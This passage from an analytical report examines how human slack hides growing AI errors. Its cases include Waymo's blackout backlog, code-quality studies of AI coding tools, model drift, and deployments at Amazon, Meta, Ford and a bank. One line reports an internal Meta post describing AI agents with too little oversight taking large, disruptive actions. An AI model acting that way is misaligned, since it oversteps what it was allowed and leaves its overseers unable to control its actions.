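| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall of its cars |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area. They stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer, unable to proceed without outside help. (A summary by the county's transportation authority, SFCTA, mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is more cars than Waymo had there.) The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

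The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved blocked public transit, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. Officials think the true numbers were higher because staff were too busy to record everything.

Waymo's telephone line for emergency services also jammed. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of more than two and a half hours, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The blackout had overloaded two groups of backup staff at once, those who help the cars and those who help the people trying to move them.

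Waymo and the city disagree about when the trouble started. In its filing, Waymo reported no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours. The city's emergency director told a hearing in March that the cars had problems almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The car that blocked a fire crew at 2:20 p.m. supports the city's account, but one car isn't enough to show that the remote staff were already overloaded.

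### A queue or a collapse?

Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or how long each one took, so it's impossible to tell whether this was an ordinary queue or something closer to Rudolph and Repenning's vicious circle. There are some hints of a vicious circle. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which could have led to more stuck cars and more requests. Smith also speculated that Waymo might lack a good system for sorting requests when there are too many, which could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause.

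A rough calculation suggests that the total number of dark signals doesn't explain the backlog. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If the number was similar in December and each of the 7,000 crossings needed a check, requests spread evenly over the six hours before the suspension would have averaged about 20 a minute, or one per agent every three and a half minutes. A quick confirmation should take less time than that.

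So the requests probably came in bunches, took a long time to answer, or reached a team that was already busy with cars in other cities. Any of these could overload a team whose average workload looked manageable. The agents were already pooled to serve the whole fleet, but there still weren't enough of them to handle the problems in one city that evening.

### What had gone unnoticed

A sudden outside event was the immediate cause of the overload, and the cars sent requests for help as Waymo had designed them to. There is no evidence that they made more mistakes in December than in earlier months, so the blackout does not show an AI system getting worse while people cover for it. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

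One part of the story does fit the argument about slack, because a latent failure was growing, though it lay in the procedures and staffing around the AI. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, that they had worked in smaller outages, and that it was now adjusting them "to match our current scale". With a small fleet, even a large blackout would have produced a manageable number of requests. Each additional car raised the number a blackout could produce, but the extra risk had no visible effect on ordinary days, when the traffic lights worked.

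At least one weakness was visible before the blackout rather than hidden by slack. Six months earlier, on June 8, 2025, dispatchers handling another emergency called Waymo's hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the phone without an effective response, until the mayor sent a text message.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which would give it a chance to act before a backlog forms. It can also now tell the cars that an area has lost power. A Waymo director said that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This should prevent the same backlog, but it removes a human check, so more now depends on how well the cars handle dark intersections on their own.

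Later stoppages had different causes and don't test that fix. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco in the traffic after a fireworks show, and several ran out of battery (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). On November 18, Waymo paused its service in the city after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Both cases show that an event affecting a whole city can stop many cars at once. SFMTA has asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet.

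Outsiders still have difficulty judging how much spare capacity these companies have. Senator Ed Markey asked seven makers of self-driving vehicles about their remote staff. None disclosed how often those employees have to step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo has published the size of its remote team, but without knowing the team's workload, outsiders cannot calculate how close it is to its limit on an ordinary day.

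## Why damage builds up and margins shrink

The risk that a blackout posed to Waymo grew unnoticed as the company added cars. Damage from AI can also build up unnoticed, and the slack that protects against it may shrink at the same time.

Damage builds up when new errors outnumber repairs. If the claims office's desk repairs every error in the week it occurs, none carry over to the next, and the office can go on like this for years. Unrepaired errors stay in customers' files, and this stock can keep growing even after the rate of new errors falls, as long as that rate is still higher than the rate of repair.

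Suppose 25 wrong records enter the files each week, and staff come across and fix 5% of the existing ones in the same time. The number of wrong records rises toward 500, the level at which staff fix 25 a week. If a better AI halves the number of new wrong records when the files hold only 100, the total still keeps rising, toward 250.

Wrong records can also produce new ones if the AI reads old files when it decides new claims. If each wrong record has a 3% chance of leading to another each week, then:

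weekly change in wrong records = 25 + 3% of the stock − 5% of the stock

The stock of wrong records now rises toward 1,250 instead of 500. If the office cuts staff and those who remain find only 2.5% of the wrong records each week, the stock never levels off. These numbers are invented, and there is little evidence yet about how often AI errors multiply this way.

A company can also run short of experienced staff if it stops training replacements. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) argues that plausible AI output makes a company think it has replaced its skilled people, so it hires fewer juniors and runs short of experts years later. The paper has no new data, but the delay is easy to work out. Suppose a team has 20 experts, a tenth of them leave each year, and two juniors finish a four-year training each year to replace them. If the company stops hiring juniors, the number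 of experts stays at 20 for four years, because the juniors already in training keep qualifying. Two years after that, about 16 experts are left. If the company then starts hiring again, the team will shrink to about 11 before the first new juniors qualify.

### Code that becomes harder to change

Technical debt is the extra work that today's shortcuts in code create later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured it in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, and compared them with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as much code as expected, but the gain was gone after two months. There were lasting increases of 30% in warnings from automatic code checkers and 42% in code complexity, a measure of how hard the logic is to follow.

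Much of the extra complexity came from having more code, but after allowing for size, the researchers still found about 9% more complexity with Cursor. They estimated that complex code slows later work, but that complexity would have to increase about threefold to cancel Cursor's boost to speed. The added complexity alone therefore can't explain why the boost ended so soon, and the researchers suspect that some frustrated developers stopped using Cursor. They couldn't check this because they identified adopters by a settings file and didn't know how much anyone used the tool.

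The damage also varies a lot between teams. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined open-source projects whose first visible AI tool was a coding agent. Complexity rose by 27% in projects that gave the agent shared written instructions, such as coding rules, and by 53% in projects that didn't. Both groups sped up. The instructions may not have caused the difference, because teams that write them may also be more careful or use better models. Instructions could also go out of date. In a separate sample of company projects, teams never revised 74% of instruction files after adding them.

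*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from humans and five commercial agents and followed the merged ones for 90 days. On several measures, the agents differed more from one another than from the humans.

While the studies above compare groups of projects, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked individual code issues in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after 302,600 commits by AI assistants in 6,299 public projects, and found 484,366 new issues. Of the issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still there at the time of the study. The number of surviving issues had grown from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 in February 2026.

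Nearly nine in ten of the new issues were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. The AI assistants removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), so the total number may not have grown. But they added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed. The study did not compare the assistants with human programmers, and when two of the researchers checked a sample of the issues by hand, about one in seven was a false alarm.

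Automatic checkers also can't detect whether anyone on the team understands the code. Researchers call this lack of understanding comprehension debt. Developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said they knowingly put off understanding AI-written code as long as it worked. When it broke, some handed the bug back to the AI, which kept the project moving but made them more dependent on the tool. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) cites a controlled study in which participants with AI guidance completed their tasks but were significantly worse at explaining what they had learned or applying it elsewhere.

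Comprehension debt is hard to infer from how much a team uses AI. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that heavy users can have little of it if they test and can explain the code, while a single critical component that nobody understands can create a lot. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (November 2026) still describes the evidence as scarce.

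### Models that age

Like the hypothetical bank's credit-scoring model, a real model can get worse without changing, because its cases no longer match the data it learned from. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors on four successive periods using the F1 score, which combines the share of frauds a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Without updates, a model's score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. Retraining helped but didn't stop the decline, and the best retrained model scored 0.22 in the last period. Fraud also became rarer, which by itself makes a high F1 score harder to reach, so outdated training data may explain only part of the drop.

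A model can age faster when someone is trying to beat it. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors that look for web domains generated by malicious software, whose makers keep changing their methods. The share of malicious domains that the detectors missed rose sharply with the number of years since training. Models outside security age too. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) shows a widening gap between a model trained once, in January 2012, and one updated monthly.

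*High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues in which 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets got worse over time. It warns against taking this as the share of pathology tools that will deteriorate, and treats deterioration as a risk rather than a certainty. Hospitals may still be slow to notice when a tool gets worse. According to *Validation is not enough*, they tend to treat a good result on past data as evidence that a model will stay reliable, even though record-keeping and treatment keep changing after deployment.

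The rise in the AI's error rate in the claims office could be aging of this kind. The stock is the mismatch between the model and current claims, and retraining reduces it. The aging studies measured models by themselves, so they don't show how long a team of correctors could hide the decline. Aging may also be less of a problem for a company that rents a frequently updated model, though the updates can introduce new errors.

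### When better models still mean more errors

Newer models generally make fewer mistakes at a given task, but the total number of errors also depends on the volume of work. If a new model cuts the claims office's error rate from 2% to 1% and the office increases its volume from 10,000 claims a week to 30,000, errors rise from 200 a week to 300.

For the load to fall, the error rate has to drop by more than the growth in volume makes up for:

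| Volume grows to | Error rate must fall by more than |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% |
| 2 times | 50% |
| 3 times | 67% |
| 10 times | 90% |

Data from Liu and colleagues allow a rough check of which effect was larger in open-source programming. The latest three months of their data contain 147,979 AI commits, 2.6 times the 56,955 in a three-month period half a year earlier. New issues per commit hardly changed, rising from 1.57 to 1.64, so total new issues grew 2.7 times. The later commits may have been larger or in different kinds of projects, so this doesn't show that the models failed to improve. The data also end in early 2026, and newer models are better at programming.

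Studies of whole projects show a little evidence of progress. Warnings rose by 30% after projects adopted Cursor, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite a later study of coding agents in which warnings rose by only about 18%. Complexity rose almost as much in the later study (39%) as in the Cursor study (42%). The tools and projects differed, so this comparison is also rough.

A falling error rate is most likely to reduce the total number of errors where the volume of work has a natural limit. An insurer receives only so many claims. Once the AI handles all 30,000 a week, any further fall in the error rate means fewer errors. At 0.5%, the desk would have 150 errors a week, fewer than it started with. Code and email have no such limit, because people produce more of them when producing them gets easier. A better model could also find and repair old errors, as AI assistants seem to do with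 code smells.

But fewer errors don't always mean less work. If a better model eliminates the easy mistakes, the remaining ones may take longer to repair. If each of the 300 errors takes twice as long to repair as errors did before, they would take the desk as long as 600 of the old errors, and it can handle only 500 of those.

### Better before worse

An organization can also lose slack through its own decisions, even if the AI's error load stays the same. Repenning and Sterman (2001) describe a common way this happens, the "capability trap", in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. They developed the idea from case studies of companies in industries such as cars, chemicals and electronics.

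A team's output depends on how many hours it works and on its capability, which is how much it gets done in an hour. Maintenance and training take hours from production now but raise capability later. If a manager cuts them, output goes up immediately, because people have more time to produce and capability takes a while to decline. Repenning and Sterman call this delay a grace period. When output does start to fall, the manager is likely to demand still more production, which leaves even less time for maintenance.

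For example, suppose the correction desk's staff work 400 hours a week. They spend 40 hours on training and tracing the causes of errors, and in the other 360 they can repair 500 errors. If the manager cancels the 40 hours, the desk can repair about 556 errors a week. Suppose its capability then declines by 1% a week. Capacity is back to 500 after about ten weeks and down to about 428 after six months. A manager who reviewed the decision after two months would conclude that it had worked.

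Managers can also misjudge why output rose. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a company that needs six more hours of productive work a week from each employee. Under pressure, employees find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and maintenance. The managers see six hours' worth of extra output and credit all of it to harder work, so they overestimate the benefit of pressure by a factor of three.

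Employees have reasons to hide problems. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid their defects, hoping somebody else's would come out first. Masking may therefore last even in an office where people can speak up, because in companies like this one they expect to be punished for it.

*The Capability Trap*, a later conference abstract, suggests that the same thing happens in US health care and contributed to a fatal bridge collapse in Minneapolis. The original evidence is mostly about maintenance and process improvement in industry, so it is an inference that companies will treat checking AI output the same way.

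### A lower standard becomes normal

Staff can also absorb too much work by doing each piece of it less thoroughly. Rogelio Oliva and Sterman studied this in *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime*, using interviews, observation, records and a simulation of a British bank's consumer-lending center. When there were too many customers, employees worked some overtime but also spent less time on each customer. They eventually came to see the shorter time as normal. The standard didn't return to its old level when the pressure eased, so temporary overloads reduced revenue and permanently worsened service.

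The lower standard also hid the shortage of staff. If a bank calculates its staffing needs from the time employees currently spend on each customer, rushed work looks like higher productivity.

The same could happen to people who check AI output. Suppose ten reviewers spend 12 minutes on each case until a busy period forces them down to ten. If they keep that pace afterwards, the old workload takes only about 83% of their time, and the team appears overstaffed by more than one and a half people. A manager who cuts those positions makes the rushed pace permanent. The loss may also take longer to show than it did at the bank, because customers can feel rushed in a conversation but can't see how carefully someone read an AI's draft.

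The Oliva and Sterman study covers one lending center, and its results come partly from a model. The fall in human code review at the software company described earlier would fit the same pattern if it lasted after the workload eased, but the data from that company don't cover such a period.

### Cutting the correction desk in week 10

At the original claims office, cutting the desk's capacity from 500 to 400 errors a week in week 15 made it reach its limit ten weeks sooner. Suppose the manager instead cuts capacity to 350 in week 10, when the AI makes 300 errors. No errors are escaping, and the smaller desk could still catch 50 more a week.

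But the AI's errors are growing by ten a week, so with the cut, the desk is full in week 15 instead of week 30. The cut removes 30% of the desk's total capacity, but three-quarters of its spare capacity.

| Week | AI errors | Escaped errors with a capacity of 500 | Escaped errors after the cut to 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 350 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 400 | 0 | 50 |
| 30 | 500 | 0 | 150 |
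| 40 | 600 | 100 | 250 |

Over the 40 weeks, 3,250 errors escape instead of 550. But for the first five weeks after the cut, the results are as good as before. If the manager reviews the decision after a month, they will see a cheaper desk and no escaped errors.

Reversing the cut takes time. Suppose the manager decides to restore the old capacity in week 20, when complaints reach five a week. If hiring and training take ten weeks, the desk's capacity returns to 500 in week 30, the same week the AI's errors reach 500. By then, 1,050 errors have escaped, and the office again has no spare capacity.

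### Drift

Drift takes many small steps, unlike a single mistaken cut like this one. In 1997 Jens Rasmussen, who later wrote the study of overfull hospitals with Cook, described work as taking place inside three boundaries: the cost an organization can survive, the workload people will accept, and the limit of safe operation.

Managers try to keep costs down, and employees look for easier ways to do their work. Both pressures tend to move work toward the boundary of safe operation. People notice costs and workload every day, but they may not know where that boundary is until they have crossed it. Safety campaigns can counter these pressures, but Rasmussen doubted that they could do so for long. He preferred to make the boundary visible and teach people to cope near it.

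Rasmussen also argued that extra protections tend to decay under pressure to save money, because weakening one has no immediate visible effect as long as the others work. At a company with an AI reviewer, two human checks and a complaints team, dropping one of the human checks would seem to do no harm. The model explains why that is tempting, but a company can't use it to measure how close it is to the boundary, and Rasmussen didn't offer it for that purpose.

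The best-known account of drift in a real organization is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book on the Challenger disaster, which covers the years before managers decided to launch in the cold. On the space shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas damaged a rubber seal in one of the boosters. The design did not allow for such damage, but engineers ran tests, found that the seal could survive worse damage, and judged it safe to continue. Damage appeared again on later flights, and they repeatedly analyzed and accepted it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her view, the engineers were following NASA's procedures, and no one had to break a rule for the risk to grow.

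Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to NASA's reasoning about the damage. Officials spoke of a safety factor of three because a seal had eroded only a third of the way to failure. Feynman replied that the seals weren't supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong. The claims office could make the same mistake. If it expected a 2% error rate, finds 3% and sees that the desk can cope, it may treat 3% as normal, and then 4%. The desk does have spare capacity, but that doesn't explain why the AI is making more errors.

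### Near misses that look like successes

People accept such warnings partly because a lucky outcome makes the decisions before it look good. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in experiments published in 2008. They asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of a fictional space mission who had skipped some checks under time pressure. In one version, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be. In a third, the same flaw destroyed the mission.

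People rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free mission, and much lower after the failure, even though the manager's decisions were the same each time. In another experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they would drive a Mars rover through a possible storm. Those who knew the rover had come through similar conditions before were more willing to take the risk, although the researchers had told everyone the odds of damage.

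When a clerk at the correction desk finds a wrong payment during an ordinary check, it is fair to count that as a success. If she finds it only because she happens to know the customer, it is a near miss, but the log records both cases as corrected errors.

The effect isn't inevitable. In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became more cautious if they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, rather than one that was avoided. A company could therefore ask staff to record both that somebody caught a serious AI error and how close it came to getting through. The experiments used hypothetical decisions, so seeing near misses this way might have less effect on people who deal with the same hazard every day.

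### Organizations that rebuild their margins

Some organizations do notice the decline and reverse it. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that it was spending 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the best companies in its industry, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants' uptime was 10% to 15% lower. Du Pont was spending so much of the money on emergency repairs that it did too little planned maintenance to prevent further breakdowns. A team built a simulation of the problem and turned it into a game in which players who invested in planned maintenance saw costs rise before they fell.

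Repenning and Sterman report that maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the program by the end of 1993. At 23 comparable plants that didn't, costs rose by an average of 7%. The plants that took part may already have had better managers, so the program may not have caused the whole difference.

BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same approach in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the managers had played the game and expected that. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. One team took two weeks and $5,000 to eliminate butane waste that had cost $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and its solution for eight years. BP had announced that it would close the refinery, but another company bought it in 1998 and kept it open.

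These cases are evidence that organizations don't inevitably lose their slack, but they also show that keeping it is hard. One member of the Du Pont team complained that as soon as problems decreased, the company would take people away from the work and the problems would return. Company-wide job cuts later limited the program. Repenning and Sterman found that successes like these were exceptions among the companies they studied.

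Critics' more basic complaint about drift is that people identify it only after an accident. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Investigators who start from a disaster can usually find a series of compromises that led up to it, but hardly anyone investigates the companies that made similar compromises without harm. NASA had accepted many other known hazards that never destroyed a shuttle, so a history of the one that did can't show how well accepting a hazard predicts an accident.

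Studies with a comparison group and measurements chosen in advance, like the Cursor study, are less open to this criticism. But they measure warnings and complexity rather than accidents, and they don't record whether the teams were also losing the people who could deal with these problems.

The criticism also applies to the claims office. If the AI's errors had stayed at 300 a week, cutting the desk to 350 would have been a sensible saving, and nobody would have called it drift. No errors were escaping in week 10 in either case, so the manager could have seen the difference only by looking at the desk's repairs.

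## What AI deployments have shown so far

Companies rarely publish how many AI errors their staff repair, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a real deployment resembles the claims office. A few cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented in enough detail to examine whether a problem was growing, whether slack hid it, and whether harm rose abruptly when the slack ran out. An older case that didn't involve modern AI shows slack hiding a problem more clearly than any of these.

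### Amazon's outages

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail business reviewed four serious incidents that occurred within a week. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for the meeting. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes the note as describing a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each one did widespread damage. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and said that safeguards for the new uses of AI were "not yet fully established".

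The trend went back to the third quarter of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Someone deleted the reference to AI before the meeting, but the Financial Times saw both versions.

Amazon disputes much of this, saying that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. The Financial Times had also reported, from the same briefing note, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing a new approval rule.

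Amazon called the cause of the one AI-related incident "unrelated to AI", even though an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool took from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon reasoned that its systems should have kept the engineer's mistake from spreading so far. That is a fair point about the size of the outage, but the AI's advice still seems to have been one of the causes. The outdated wiki and the lack of a limit on how far a mistake could spread were latent failures, and the engineer who might have caught the bad advice acted on it instead.

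Amazon told reporters that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools, but it provided no data for anyone else to check, according to The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*.

Four incidents in a week is hard to interpret without knowing how often incidents normally occur. If Amazon's retail business averages one serious incident a week and they occur at random, about 63% of years will include a week with four or more. If it averages one a month, such a week should occur in about one year in 200.

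Even if the briefing note was right about AI, it describes safeguards that Amazon hadn't finished building, rather than slack running out. No public evidence shows that engineers had earlier been quietly absorbing a growing number of AI errors.

In December 2025 an incident disrupted one service in one region of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. The Financial Times linked it to an AI coding tool, but Amazon blamed access controls that a user had set up wrongly, and said no customers had asked about the interruption. Amazon nevertheless began requiring a second engineer to review access to live systems. In this case it responded to a small failure by adding a human check, which is the opposite of what the fourth premise of the slack argument predicts. GeekWire also covers a dispute over a second AWS incident, which Amazon says never happened.

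### Meta's internal figures

Meta's figures are more useful because they include the time employees spent on repairs. A Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), made them public. In January 2026, Meta's leaders planned to have AI agents take over much of the company's daily work and considered cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Meta laid off 10% of its employees on May 20. The night before, it had called off planning for a second round due in November.

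Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, collects four changes from a year earlier:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| New or improved features that reached users | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time employees spent fixing those incidents | +70% |

Incidents per code change fell by more than half (1.4 ÷ 3.2 = 0.44), while incidents per feature hardly changed (1.4 ÷ 1.36 = 1.03). Features are probably the better comparison, since AI makes code changes easy to produce and users benefit only from changes that improve something. Both ratios are rough, because the incidents may not all come from the systems in the first row.

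Each incident also took about 21% more staff time (1.7 ÷ 1.4 = 1.21). Meta's employees were therefore absorbing a growing problem, which fits the argument, but they weren't hiding it. Infrastructure teams were already worried in March, when someone posted internally about "reliability warning signs", according to TechSpot. In April another post described AI agents with too little oversight taking large, disruptive actions that a person probably wouldn't take.

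The warnings came within about three months of the January retreat, and the plan lasted only four months (Stan, 2026, *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*). It's less clear that the warnings changed anyone's mind. Employees were in open revolt, some investors were questioning Meta's spending, and the agents weren't producing the expected gains. Leaders might have cancelled the second round for those reasons even if reliability had been fine.

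The figures also can't show whether incidents rose steadily or jumped, because they compare only two periods.

### A rollback rate that doubled

In a much smaller case, automatic checks absorbed and recorded the failures. *20 months on a platform for real-time quality analysis of video streams* (2026) is a developer's account of a project that began using AI coding agents. Before the agents, a typical release contained about two code changes, and about 8% of releases failed. With the agents, a typical release contained about ten changes, and about 17% failed. Automatic health checks caught every failure and restored the previous version before the new one had fully replaced it.

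Outage counts alone would have given little reason to worry in either period, but the rollback rate showed that the safeguard was being used twice as often per release.

The developer concluded that quality had got worse, and blamed the size of the releases more than the individual changes. A short calculation supports the second part. Suppose changes fail independently, and one bad change sinks the whole release. If p is the chance that a single change fails and n is the number of changes in a release, then:

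share of releases that fail = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 8% of releases fail with two changes in each, about 4.1% of changes are bad, compared with about 1.8% if 17% of releases fail with ten changes in each. If the agents' changes had been bad as often as the earlier ones, about 34% of releases would have failed. On these assumptions, individual changes got better, and the developer could reduce failures per release by going back to smaller releases.

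This is one person's blog post about one platform, and the health checks could count only the failures they could recognize. They might have passed a release that ran smoothly but misjudged video quality. Still, it is a real, small-scale example of a problem that can occur across a whole company. The workload on a safeguard rose, someone had a record of the increase, and that record helped identify the cause.

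AI can also make it safer to release more code. Meta used a tool that estimates how likely a code change is to cause an incident. Companies often freeze changes during important events, but during one in 2024 the tool let Meta's engineers put through more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked. Meta reports minimal impact on live systems. That claim is self-reported and imprecise, but a deployment in which quality held up is as relevant to the argument as one that failed.

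### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford's experience is more complicated than the popular story that the company replaced people with AI and then needed them back.

Ford hired 350 veteran engineers over the three years before a June 24, 2026 call with executives, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers*, which carries Bloomberg's report of the call. Many were former employees, and others came from suppliers. GoAuto adds that some were promotions. A written statement from Ford (2026) puts the figure at roughly 300 and doesn't mention any disappointment with AI.

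Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, said that the company had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product by giving AI its design requirements. The veteran engineers Ford hired now run compulsory design reviews, train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools. Ford still uses AI for inspection. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, reports that one system has more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants.

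Ford's quality problems were visible in its recalls, but only after a delay. Recalls were costing it $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, and by July 2025 it had issued 90 in a single year, more than any carmaker before it. Galhotra called recalls a "lagging indicator" because a bad design can take years to reach customers and fail, so they largely reflect engineers' past decisions. Like masking, this delay can let managers see acceptable results while new faults accumulate, even if nobody is repairing those faults in the meantime.

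The slack argument fits Ford's case better if the veterans' experience was the slack, like the operators' skills in Bainbridge's automated plants. Poon admitted that Ford had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers. Ford hasn't published data that would test this explanation, such as defect rates before and after experienced people left.

It is also unclear how much the veterans improved quality. Ford rose from 10th among mainstream brands to first in the 2026 J.D. Power survey, which asks buyers about problems in their first three months with a new car. But over the same few years, it also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, reorganized its engineering and manufacturing, and overhauled its software testing. The largest improvement was in infotainment systems, which Ford credits to better software. Ford (2026) also reports lower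 warranty costs in 2025, but the company was still the most recalled carmaker in the US in June 2026.

### A bank that counted the wrong calls

The problem came to light much faster at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In June 2025 the bank began using an AI "voice bot" to find out what callers wanted and direct them to the right specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In late July it announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*.

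This didn't match employees' own experience. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank reversed its decision on August 21, after what Crozier (2025) describes in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* as a three-week review.

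The bank told Information Age that it "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", and it apologized to the 45 employees. The union said managers admitted they hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months.

The bank's claim and the employees' complaint could both be true. If the bot handled 2,000 calls a week while other causes added a hypothetical 3,000, employees would have 1,000 more to answer. The bank had measured how much work the bot removed instead of how much remained.

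Overtime and team leaders provided the slack here, and it covered for a shortage of staff, not for AI errors. No one has shown that the bot gave callers wrong information or that customers suffered. The case does show that slack may not hide a problem for long when the people providing it can talk to each other and have somewhere to complain. The apology came about two months after the bot was introduced.

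### Meta's moderators

Meta has not reversed its use of AI in content moderation, and the outcome there is still uncertain. AI was already doing half of the company's content review in June 2026, and Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that the share would grow by the end of the year.

By November, employees were telling the Guardian that the result was a mess. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarizes their complaints that the AI removes posts it shouldn't, especially in languages other than English, and that users find it harder to get mistakes corrected. They also say that some teams have only two-thirds or half of their former staff, and that one employee tried to contact several teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

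Meta rejects this account. It says that in its latest tests, the AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations, and that users can appeal.

These accounts may be compatible, because an average can improve while results get worse in some languages, and a test of the AI's decisions doesn't measure how well Meta handles the mistakes that remain. If total mistakes fell by 13% but a team handling them lost half its staff, each person would have 74% more to handle (0.87 ÷ 0.5 = 1.74). If the team kept two-thirds of its staff, each would have about 30% more. Both figures assume that the amount of content stayed the same and that the 13% applies to all of it, neither of which Meta has said.

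Of the recent cases, this one most closely matches the early stage of the pattern described in this report. Meta is cutting back on the people who catch its AI's mistakes while its headline measure looks good. But the AI could also really be working better than the people it replaced. The complaints come from a few anonymous employees and the reassurance comes from Meta itself. Appeal times and the share of appeals that succeed, broken down by language, would be much better evidence.

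### Horizon, where other people paid

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal lasted much longer. Horizon is a Fujitsu accounting system that the Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. It isn't AI in the modern sense. Independent businesspeople called sub-postmasters ran most of the branches. Horizon sometimes showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts when no money was missing.

The Post Office held sub-postmasters responsible for these shortfalls, and many covered them with their own savings or money borrowed from relatives. Each payment made the accounts balance again. The errors cost the Post Office little at first because the sub-postmasters' money provided the slack.

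Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, called the helpline about a shortfall of around £2,000 and watched it double as she followed the instructions. She later remortgaged her home to pay the Post Office and pleaded guilty to false accounting. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

A bug in the Post Office's Horizon system went unfixed for five years because people treated each error it caused as a bookkeeping slip. In October 2015, a Scottish branch recorded an £8,000 cash delivery four times, which created a false shortfall of £24,000. Investigators then found that the same fault had occurred 112 times at 88 branches since 2010, according to the High Court's 2019 judgment on Horizon. In 108 of those cases, the branch or the Post Office had corrected the figures at the time.

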